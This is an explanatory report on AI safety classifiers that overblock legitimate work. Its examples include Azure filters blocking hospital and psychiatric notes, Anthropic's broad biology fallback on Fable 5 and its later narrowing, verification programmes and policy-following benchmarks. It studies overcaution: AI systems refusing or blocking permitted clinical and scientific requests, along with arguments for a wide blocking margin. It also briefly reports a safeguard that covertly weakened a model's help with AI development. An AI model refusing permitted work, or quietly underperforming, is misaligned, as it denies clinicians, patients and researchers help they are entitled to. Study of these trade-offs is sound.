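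Tests on harmless questions also do not measure the benefit of blocking. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 1,100 high-risk medical requests on subjects such as covert poisoning and overdose. They found that safety classifiers prevented some unsafe answers but blocked inconsistently and often gave no safe help instead. But the study counted dangerous answers rather than injuries. Whether a block prevents harm depends on what the person intended and whether they could find the same information elsewhere.

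## AI classifiers in hospitals and public products

Hospital notes contain a lot of language that would look alarming in a public chatbot. A team at Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust with five hospitals in north-west London, was building a tool to draft discharge summaries, which record a patient's stay and what should happen next. The tool collected each patient's notes and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) reports that Azure's default filter classified some of the language as violent and blocked the prompts. The trust installed a custom filter configuration to prevent the blocking.

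Carenzo and colleagues did not report how many of the 52 patients' records the filter blocked, which passages triggered it, or what the new configuration let through. The passages were probably descriptions of violence or surgery, such as stabbings and assaults in admission notes or incisions in operation notes. The blocks can't have delayed anyone's discharge, because the team used anonymised records of past stays. Doctors using the tool on a ward would have had to write the blocked summaries by hand.

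The tool also sent far more text than most people type into a chatbot. It joined a patient's notes into a single document, and some documents, with the instructions, exceeded GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 95,000 words. One flagged passage can be enough to block a whole prompt. If a filter wrongly flags one page in a hundred, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one page in about 63 percent of 100-page records. A filter that seems accurate on short messages may therefore be unusable on hospital records.

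With the final version of the tool, doctors were willing to sign eight of nine test summaries, five of them after minor changes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that GPT-4 could summarize the notes once the filter let them through.

### Notes on self-harm and abuse

On Microsoft's public question-and-answer forum, other developers have described similar failures. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, wrote that his transcription tool worked well for doctors but had problems when he extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists. The filter blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions", which clinicians have to record. He had customised the filter, loosened its other categories as far as Microsoft allowed and asked for an exception on self-harm, but saw no change.

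Two others had already chosen the loosest ordinary filter setting. *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025) describes turning recorded appointments into doctors' notes, a process that could stop partway if a patient mentioned violence or self-harm. *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content* (B.B, 2026) describes summarising meetings between support workers and their clients, some of whom were victims of crime. Such meetings are often held to discuss past abuse or assault, but the filter could block a summary because the client had talked about it.

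A month before his post about doctors' notes, Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*, described a tool meant to detect and respond to signs of self-harm. Some runs failed to finish, apparently because the filter, a safeguard against self-harm, interrupted them. The AI model also sometimes failed to follow its instructions.

Müller's blocked notes and the blocked transcripts need different fixes. "Suicidal thoughts denied" records that a patient reports no such thoughts, and hardly anyone in crisis would phrase a message that way. A classifier that interpreted language more accurately could allow the note without information about who wrote it. But if a client tells a support worker that she cut herself last night, the transcript contains the same words she might type into a public chatbot, so more accurate interpretation won't help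 much. The classifier needs context showing that a support worker has already heard her and that the product only has to write a summary.

A Microsoft moderator acknowledged to Müller that the filter could wrongly treat clinical notes as unsafe because it could not by itself tell an assessment from a real expression of intent. The moderator suggested having a clinician check each transcript and send only approved or redacted parts to the AI model. Checking every transcript would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, and redaction could remove findings that clinicians must record. The moderator also suggested labeling each note as psychiatric and written by an authenticated clinician, but did not promise that this would work. Anyone could type the same label.

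These posts come from three developers, all using the same company's filter. Developers whose tools work have little reason to post, and none of the three counted how many notes the filter had blocked and allowed. Like the Imperial case, the posts show that the failure occurs, but they can't provide an overblock rate. The settings are also self-reported, and a Microsoft moderator advised B.B to check that the thresholds were at their loosest.

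### Fable 5's launch

Microsoft's moderators treated the blocks on clinical notes as mistakes, but Anthropic blocked most biology questions on purpose when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that separate classifiers would check for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would see a notice.

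Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the fallback as covering "certain" biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic wrote "most" in its announcement, and in August the company said it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it broadened them because it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's newest models outperformed specialised protein models without specific training. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus.

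Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic suspended it under a US government export control directive. It returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The broad biology classifier stayed in place until 6 August, so the public used Fable 5 with that classifier for less than six weeks in all.

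### Under 5 percent of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate could still be very high in one profession if few of the model's users belong to it. The numbers below are invented.

| Users | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 196 | 2% |
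| All users | 10,000 | 376 | 3.8% |

In this case, Anthropic could truthfully advertise a rate under 5 percent even though a biologist would find the model nearly useless for her work. If biologists then stopped using Fable 5, the overall rate would fall further without any improvement in the classifier.

Counting by session also understates the burden, because a session with one fallback counts the same as a session with twenty. In Anthropic's apps, a single fallback moves the rest of the conversation to the less capable model unless the user switches back, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

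The 5 percent figure came from what Anthropic called early data, gathered before most people had used the model. Anthropic didn't say who the early users were. Most of the customers quoted in its announcement worked in software, finance or law, and if the early users did similar work, few of their sessions would have been about biology.

### The case for a wide margin

Anthropic defended the broad classifier at more length in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Skilled attackers can also disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and the two often overlap. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxins in snake venom. Anthropic therefore blocked a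 "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, in case some were not.

Under the decision rule for blocking, a large enough harm can justify blocking requests that are very unlikely to lead to it. If one miss did as much damage as a million needless fallbacks, blocking would do less expected damage than allowing any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to that harm. The fallback strengthens the case for blocking because it makes each wrong block less harmful.

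But the fallback also limits how much harm a block can prevent. Opus can explain how the body builds an antibody, so sending that question to Opus makes little difference to a student or an attacker. The classifier prevents harm mainly on tasks where Fable 5 is much better than Opus, which are also the tasks where a legitimate biologist loses most from the switch. Anthropic said its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

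Anthropic blocked easy questions as well because it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate them from the dangerous ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, since biologists would have had no access to Fable 5 during the delay either, and everyone else benefited from the earlier release. The argument becomes weaker if Anthropic keeps the broad classifier once a better one is ready.

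Some of the criticism came from people close to the company. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped they could be tuned over time (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would hold back people working on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and does more harm than good.

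Neyshabur and most of the critics Goldman quoted were objecting mainly to a different safeguard, which secretly weakened Fable 5's help with AI development. Anthropic soon agreed to make that safeguard visible. But Neyshabur's argument still applies to biology. If blocking delays a treatment, a wrong block does much more harm than annoying a user, and the threshold for blocking should rise. Anthropic accepts part of this, since it describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. The two sides disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much research the safeguards delay, and neither has published estimates of both.

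The blocking also irritated users. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that it had become a running joke, with one observer quipping that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Users also complained that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic's classifier learns from examples based on a written set of rules, which the company calls a constitution. The rules describe which biology requests the classifier should flag and which it should allow. To narrow the classifier, Anthropic took these steps over several weeks:

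1. Staff rewrote the rules, describing harmless uses in detail so that the classifier could allow them.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Staff produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. They retrained the classifier on that data.
5. They checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research with possible dangerous uses, while allowing more harmless ones.

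In Anthropic's testing, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. The company expected people to notice the difference in questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

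Rewriting a classifier's rule is like correcting a site's label in a web filter, except that the new rule can change the verdict on thousands of questions nobody has asked yet, rather than on one site. It can also introduce new mistakes on a similar scale, so testing for misses matters more.

Anthropic's announcement did not include a miss rate for either version of the classifier, so the 85 percent reduction in biology fallbacks is hard to interpret. Suppose that before the update, 10 of every 100 fallbacks were for requests the classifier was right to flag, and that the new version produces 15 fallbacks instead of 100. If it still catches all 10 dangerous requests, needless fallbacks have dropped from 90 to 5. If it catches only 5, needless fallbacks have dropped from 90 to 10, and 5 dangerous requests now get through.

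Anthropic described the update as both a shift in the boundary and an improvement in the classifier's ability to distinguish harmless requests from risky ones. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. This matters because shifting the boundary alone would normally cause more misses, as loosening a web filter does. Anthropic may have withheld the miss rate for security, since it could help attackers judge their chances, but they could not learn from a single figure which requests get through.

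The company also didn't say how many legitimate biology requests the test included, so nobody else can calculate an overblock rate. Rerunning the July tests on medical exam questions would be a good check on the improvement, because the researchers published refusal rates for the old classifier.

### The same safeguards in different products

Because Fable 5 has other classifiers, how much an 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks reduces a product's total depends on the share that biology caused. Suppose biology caused 60 of every 100 fallbacks in a consumer app and 10 of every 100 on a platform for programmers. The August update would remove 51 of every 100 fallbacks in the app but only eight or nine of every 100 on the platform.

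When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July, it said that the new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Programmers may therefore have noticed Fable 5 getting worse over the summer, although people who used it to understand blood test results probably noticed a large improvement.

The result of a block also differs between products. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus automatically answers a flagged request unless the user has turned this off. According to Anthropic, a business that builds on the developer interface has to set up this fallback itself, and its users get no answer from Opus until it does. This probably explains why the researchers who tested Fable 5 on medical questions through that interface got refusals rather than Opus's answers. A hospital would also get refusals for flagged requests if its supplier hadn't set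 up the fallback.

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. This is a minor nuisance for a person asking short questions but matters much more in a product that reads long documents, such as Imperial's discharge tool.

### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. In its *System Card* (2026), the company judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

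That month Anthropic also reported that its biology classifier had one of the lowest false positive rates among its classifiers, though it gave no figures. The company was confident enough to charge for requests that this classifier blocked before the model produced any output, partly to make attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

A classifier with a low false positive rate can still block a virologist's legitimate questions, because Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier flags something outside the subjects it is supposed to cover. Virology is one of those subjects, so a flagged question about a vaccine counts as a correct block, however good the virologist's reasons for asking. Rockwood's eighth-graders similarly lost access to The Trevor Project's site because of an accurate label. A more accurate classifier would not help the virologist unless Anthropic also changed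 its rules or took account of who she was.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It still had strong biology safeguards, though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentioned an expanded programme through which vetted researchers can apply for looser safeguards. In early December, flagged biology requests still went to Opus 5.

Tests of the underlying model partly support both sides of the argument about the margin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. This suggests that the model helped with difficult biology, although participants may have misjudged what they could have done alone. But no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and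 the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's next risk level, but criticised the company for not making clear what result would have put it there.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives no biology fallback rate for the model, but it reports a score of 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, the version with looser safeguards. The safeguards evidently lowered the score only slightly on that mix of tasks. They are likely to matter far more for protein design, where Anthropic lists a score of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

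## Whitelisting sites and verified users

Anthropic whitelists vetted researchers when it offers them a version of its model with looser biology safeguards. Schools have whitelisted websites in their web filters for years, whereas AI companies mostly exempt people and institutions.

### How a site gets an exemption

A school administrator can override the vendor's category for a site by adding its address to a list of exceptions. The administrator can also create a custom category, a named group of addresses with its own rule about who may open them. Rockwood's "High School Allowed" label, which opened The Trevor Project's site to older pupils only, seems to have worked this way. Once the category exists, staff only have to add addresses to it.

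An exemption for a whole site can let through more than the administrator intended. If Manatee had exempted the Internet Archive so that a class could read Emily Dickinson's letters, it would have unblocked all 44 million of the site's books and texts. Some filters can exempt a single page instead, but staff then have to add another exemption for the next class's book.

The owner of a blocked site can't edit a school's list, but can ask the filter's vendor to change the site's category. If the vendor agrees, the change applies in every school that uses the filter, so one successful appeal can unblock the site in more schools than hundreds of local exemptions would. But an appeal usually fails if the label was accurate. The Trevor Project's label in Rockwood was accurate, so only the district could lift that block.

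Site owners also have to find out that a filter is blocking them. Women's eNews reported in 2002 that organisations with medical information online usually did not know when they were blocked. Richardson, who led the JAMA study, suggested that filter companies set up a single website where anyone could check. N2H2, which had 40 percent of the school market, said it already offered a lookup service, and its spokesman said a shared one was a possibility. Without a shared service, a clinic had to check every product separately, because different filters often blocked different sites.

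### What a list of 586 sites would fix

Suppose a school using the strictest setting in the JAMA study had exempted all 586 health sites recommended for teenagers. The filters blocked 23 percent of those sites on average, and the exemption would have made all of them accessible. It would not have unblocked any of the other 2,467 health sites, which the researchers found through searches.

| Health sites | Number | Blocked before | Blocked after |
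|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for teenagers | 586 | 135 (23%) | 0 |
| All others | 2,467 | about 592 (24%) | about 592 (24%) |
| Total | 3,053 | about 727 (24%) | about 592 (19%) |

Approving 586 sites would have cut the overall overblock rate by only 4.4 percentage points, from 23.8 to 19.4 percent. The benefit to pupils could be larger, because they may visit the recommended sites more often than the others. If $s$ is the share of legitimate visits that go to sites on the list, and $f$ is the overblock rate for everything else, then:

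$$\text{overblock rate after whitelisting} = (1-s)f$$

If half of a pupil's visits to health sites were to whitelisted sites, the filter would block 12 percent of those visits overall. To lower that to 5 percent, the rate at the intermediate setting, whitelisted sites would have to account for about 79 percent of her visits to health sites.

That would be hard to achieve, because an administrator writing a whitelist tends to think of large national organisations first, while a pupil may need the opening hours of a local clinic or a site that launched last month. N2H2 corrected the domains in Peacefire's published test, but this similarly did nothing for the millions of domains outside it.

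### Who does the work

If a thousand districts block the same clinic's website because its label is accurate but the category is too broad, an administrator in each district has to make the same exception, and probably needs a pupil or teacher to report the block first.

Whitelisting a site after a complaint may do little for the person who complained, and mostly helps people who want the page later. British broadband providers took an average of eight days to reply to complaints in 2018, and by then a pupil who needed a page for homework may have already handed the work in.

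Asking can also be embarrassing. Some districts accept pupils' requests only through a teacher, so a girl who wants to read about abortion has to tell an adult at her school, and she may decide not to ask. A list built from requests is therefore likely to miss some sites on sexual health, the subject on which the laboratory tests found some of the highest overblock rates.

### Why lists of approved texts don't work for AI

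A website can keep the same address for years, and one exemption can benefit thousands of people. Requests to an AI model are usually new. A developer could approve the exact words "What is the lethal dose of paracetamol?", but that approval wouldn't cover a parent who asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler. A tool that summarises hospital records sends the model different notes for every patient.

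Approving exact texts can work in a few cases, such as when a product offers suggested questions as buttons. Otherwise the developer has to describe the kinds of requests to allow, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology classifier's rules in August.

Even a perfect list of allowed texts would ignore context, because it would allow each text no matter who sent it. That is fine for a question about natural selection in giraffes, but a detailed question about modifying a virus may deserve an answer when it comes from a vaccine laboratory and not from a stranger. To treat these senders differently, the company needs to know who is asking.

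### Why a claimed profession is weak evidence

A user can simply state a profession in the prompt. How much this should change the decision depends on how often harmful and legitimate users make the same claim:

$$\text{odds of harm after the claim} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of harmful users who make it}}{\text{share of legitimate users who make it}}$$

Suppose 1 percent of people who ask a certain question intend harm, and 40 percent of legitimate users can offer the evidence in each row below. The numbers are invented.

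| Evidence | Harmful users who offer it | Chance of harm given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed profession, made equally often by both groups | 40% | 1% |
| Claimed profession, made less often by harmful users | 10% | 0.25% |
| Verified professional account | 0.1% | 0.0025% |

In the first row, the company learns nothing from the claim. A company that starts relying on claims will tend to move from the second row towards the first, because people with bad intentions then have more reason to make false claims. Verification is stronger evidence because getting a false account is much harder than typing a false sentence.

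A claim can still be useful when the stakes are moderate. Most people who say they are nurses probably are, and that may be enough to justify answering a question about the dose of a common painkiller. It doesn't justify helping someone design a virus, because a single miss could be so harmful that even a 0.25 percent chance of one is far too high.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic offers its exemption as a separate product. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted organisations. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 and costs the same. Life scientists apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams apply through a separate cybersecurity programme.

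Anthropic opened access for life scientists gradually. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. Eleven weeks later, on 27 August 2026, Anthropic said that it was working with the US government on an access programme for life science professionals and had enrolled its first participants. This may be the same programme as the Life Sciences Verification Program, since both give life scientists access to Mythos models. The verification programme was still invite-only in early September, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply.

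Anthropic says the verification programme gives life science professionals "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". That description doesn't list what the remaining safeguards block, and the Mythos product page doesn't explain what the vetting checks.

According to the page, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It plans to offer a system that would instead monitor data stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements under which Anthropic retains no data, but the page mentions no such exception for life scientists. A hospital that can't leave patient records with a supplier might therefore be unable to use the model on those records.

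### OpenAI's special access programme

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gave more detail about eligibility in June 2026. The program was open to selected institutions that already had a service agreement with OpenAI. Institutions had to ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI then considered their biosafety and security controls and how they planned to use the models.

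OpenAI's models give approved institutions more detailed answers about dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. The models still block answers associated with making weapons or with other acute risks. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and the company monitors for abuse. It acknowledged that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

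Neither company's description of its life science programme gives the number of people or institutions enrolled or turned down. Anthropic has given figures for other schemes. It extended Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos for cybersecurity, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It also announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists.

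Those subscriptions make Claude cheaper but don't exempt researchers from blocking, even though applicants have to prove that they lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution. When Anthropic launched the offer in August, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to its less capable Opus models. A professor who proved that she ran a virology laboratory could get a discount, but Fable would still block her virology questions.

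### Legitimate users who can't qualify

The formula for whitelisted sites also applies to verified users if $s$ is the share of legitimate requests they send and the classifier allows all of those requests. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 percent of legitimate virology questions, and verified scientists send 20 percent of those questions. Allowing all of the scientists' questions would cut the overblock rate from 90 to 72 percent, but the classifier would still block 90 percent of everyone else's legitimate questions.

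For those scientists, verification is much more useful than a whitelist of sites, because one approval covers every question they think of later. A school that uses a whitelist has to approve each new site.

Students and independent clinicians will probably find it harder to qualify. A doctoral student may get access through her laboratory, but a student at a small teaching college may have no approved laboratory to join. A doctor who works alone may have a good reason to ask about toxicology, but he has no research institution with biosafety controls for OpenAI to assess.

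Patients have no professional status to verify. They have probably been blocked less often since Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, but someone with a rare disease who wants to understand an experimental drug may still be blocked.

A university in a poorer country may have excellent virologists but no contract with an American AI company and no staff to document its security controls. Politics can also restrict access. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in the summer, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved.

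Verifying some users can strengthen the case for blocking the rest. In the worked example, 40 percent of legitimate users get verified accounts and almost no harmful users do. Among the remaining users, the chance of harm rises from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. If the threshold for blocking were 1.5 percent, the company should answer everyone before it introduces verification and block all unverified users afterward. That could still reduce the total harm from errors, but legitimate users who can't qualify would lose answers they used to get.

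### Misuse of approved accounts

A verified account can also let harmful requests through. The person who passed the check may have hidden a dangerous purpose, or somebody else may use the account. When a company approves a whole institution, it must rely on that institution to control which staff get access.

Real scientists sometimes use AI for worrying work. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, reported five cases and noted that Anthropic had acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails against such use.

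These cases are weak evidence about verification. Anthropic had announced its first life science participants only two weeks before it published the cases, so the scientists were probably using ordinary accounts. Research that could support a weapon also doesn't prove that anyone meant to build one. But the cases do suggest that the company needs to check what an applicant plans to do, as well as whether the applicant is a real scientist.

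Companies continue to watch accounts after approving them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to all users and allows the company to limit, suspend or close an account if it suspects a violation. These measures can stop further misuse, but the company can't take back an answer it has already given. A school that exempts an unsuitable website can block it again the next day, usually with little harm done. An AI company therefore has more reason than a school to be cautious about whom it approves, and that caution leaves more legitimate scientists waiting for approval.

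Different levels of access could ease this trade-off. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security professionals, so a team can apply for the one that suits its work. A similar system for biology could let a toxicology lecturer ask about poisons without giving her help with virus design. The company could then check the lecturer less strictly than a laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens.

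## Writing a separate policy for each deployment

A per-context policy loosens or tightens a classifier for a whole product, whereas verification loosens it for particular people. With such a policy, a hospital tool can answer questions about overdoses without anyone having to vet each nurse. Rockwood's filter similarly applies different rules to older and younger pupils.

The simplest way to give a classifier this kind of context is to let each customer adjust the classifier's thresholds. A more flexible way is to send it a written policy with every request. The most complicated is to have it learn local rules from the mistakes that users report.

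### Adjusting the thresholds

Microsoft's filter rates text on four levels and always passes the lowest. A business can set each threshold at one of the other three levels, to block text rated low or above, medium or above, or high only. The settings below are invented, and each cell gives the lowest level that the filter would block.

| Deployment | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Self-harm |
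|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| School tutor | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Hospital tool | Medium | High | High | High |

If the classifier rates the question about a lethal dose of paracetamol as medium for self-harm, the chatbot and the school tutor block it, but the hospital tool lets it through. Imperial's custom configuration of this same filter stopped it from blocking hospital notes.

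Thresholds are easy to change but coarse. The hospital's setting also lets through every other message that the classifier rates as medium for self-harm, which might include one from a staff member who is thinking of suicide. If the classifier rated the paracetamol question as high, none of the three settings would let it through.

How much a stricter setting increases overblocking also depends on the text. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict setting blocks controversial text, and its loose setting allows it. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both settings on two multilingual sets of prompts. The overblock rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall it reports.

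| Prompts | Setting | Catch rate | Overblock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | Loose | 75% | 3% |
| PolyGuardPrompts | Strict | 87% | 9% |
| RTP-LX | Loose | 35% | 3% |
| RTP-LX | Strict | 83% | 29% |

On the first set, the strict setting caught 12 more of every 100 harmful prompts and blocked 6 more of every 100 harmless ones. On the second set, it caught 48 more and blocked 26 more. A business choosing a threshold can't rely on a published rate and should test the setting on text from its own users.

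### Sending a written policy with each request

A written policy can express rules that no threshold can, such as "answer questions about toxic doses, but don't help anyone hide a poisoning". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, one large and one small, that label text under whatever policy they are given. Anyone can download them, and the operator (the business or institution that runs the product) can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

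A classifier of this kind gets from a policy and a request to a verdict in roughly these steps:

1. The operator writes down what to block and what to allow, with any exceptions.
2. When a user sends a request, the product's software combines it with the policy. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the policy becomes the system message, which is the part of the input that the operator controls.
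3. The classifier compares the request with the rules. In its slowest mode, the SingGuard classifier first summarises the content, then marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and cites its evidence.
4. The classifier gives a verdict. SingGuard allows the content only if it finds no rule that the content breaks, and otherwise names the rule.
5. The product's software acts on the verdict, for example by blocking the request or showing a crisis line number.

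Suppose that a school and a hospital each write two rules, and someone types "What is the lethal dose of paracetamol?" into both products.

| Policy | Rule | Does the question match? |
|---|---|---|
| School | Block requests for the amount of a medicine that would kill or injure someone | Yes |
| School | Allow questions about how medicines affect the body | Only loosely, since the question asks for an amount |
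| Hospital | Block requests for help with harming someone or hiding a poisoning | No |
| Hospital | Allow staff to ask about toxic doses, symptoms of overdose and antidotes | Yes |

The school tutor and the hospital tool use the same classifier and receive the same question in the same words. The hospital tool answers it, but the school tutor blocks it, and the tutor's software could show the pupil a crisis line and the school nurse's contact details.

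The hospital's policy is safe only because the staff login keeps everyone else out, and the classifier can't check whether that login is in place. If the hospital later put the tool on its public website without changing the policy, the classifier would treat every visitor as a member of staff.

The school's policy still wrongly blocks a pupil who needs the figure for homework on the liver. The school could add an exception for homework, but then a pupil in distress could claim to be doing some. Exceptions also make a policy harder for a classifier to apply correctly.

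### How reliably classifiers apply a policy

The most demanding test of this is *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026). It contains 1,000 AI-written conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies. The first has about 16 rules that a classifier can judge separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules built on made-up concepts, so that a classifier can't rely on what it learned about safety in training.

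The classifier had to list every rule the conversation broke, typically about six. The table gives the share of conversations for which its list was exactly right.

| Classifier | Separate rules | With exceptions | Made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

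These scores make the classifiers look worse than they are, because a classifier that found five of the six broken rules would fail the test even though a product using it would still have blocked the conversation. Longer policies also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it judges each rule correctly 96 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 rules right in 52 percent of conversations, all 29 in 31 percent and all 33 in 26 percent. GPT-5.5's drop from 54 to 35 percent could therefore be due mostly to the longer policy. Its 13 percent on the made-up concepts is well below 26 percent, so the unfamiliar ideas seem to have made the task harder.

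Length can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard fell to 2 percent. It scored 42 percent when given one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already sorted. It could apply most of the rules individually but could not apply the whole policy at once. Checking rules one by one is a possible fix, though it means running the classifier about 29 times on each conversation.

Some of GPT-5.5's mistakes would matter in a hospital. It sometimes mistook a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied for one the chatbot endorsed, much like the filter that blocked Müller's notes on patients who denied suicidal thoughts. Models also applied exceptions too readily, based on one phrase rather than the whole conversation, so they might apply an exception for clinicians to anyone who mentions a patient.

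GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9 percent of the conversations, and the researchers left those conversations out of its scores. A real product would have to block or allow them without a verdict.

Zhang and colleagues did not test how well people do on the same task. They also combined wrongly listed rules and missed rules into a single rate, so the test can't show whether classifiers are more likely to overblock or underblock.

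OpenAI's own test was similarly strict. In its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model gets credit for a text only if it labels the text correctly under every policy supplied. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The models may still be reasonably accurate on single policies. With five policies per text, for instance, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would score about 47 percent overall.

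TechInformed reported that OpenAI also acknowledged that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better than a reasoning model on some complex risks, and that running the reasoning model on every message may be too slow or expensive. OpenAI suggested using small, fast filters to pick out the messages that need it.

### When the policy contradicts the training

Several tests suggest that classifiers are much less reliable when a policy differs from the usual rules, which is when an operator has the most reason to write its own.

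*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, a test built from 62 pairs of images. Each pair has a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies. The loosest policy allowed every image, and the strictest prohibited 59 percent, including pictures of a couple kissing.

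Every block under the loosest policy was a mistake, so the results give an overblock rate.

| Model | Overblock rate under the loosest policy |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 55% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 100% |

Llama Guard did not earn its perfect score by following the policy, because it also caught none of the prohibited images under three of the other four. GLM-4V made the opposite mistake. It blocked everything under the loosest policy, and its score of 73 under the strictest was about what a model would get by blocking every image. (The score is F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of blocks that were right.)

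The loosest policy permitted all speech but mentioned limits on incitement to violence and harassment, so a model might have had some reason to block a violent image. This slight ambiguity could explain some of the overblocking, but it hardly explains rates above 50 percent when half of the images were edited to be harmless.

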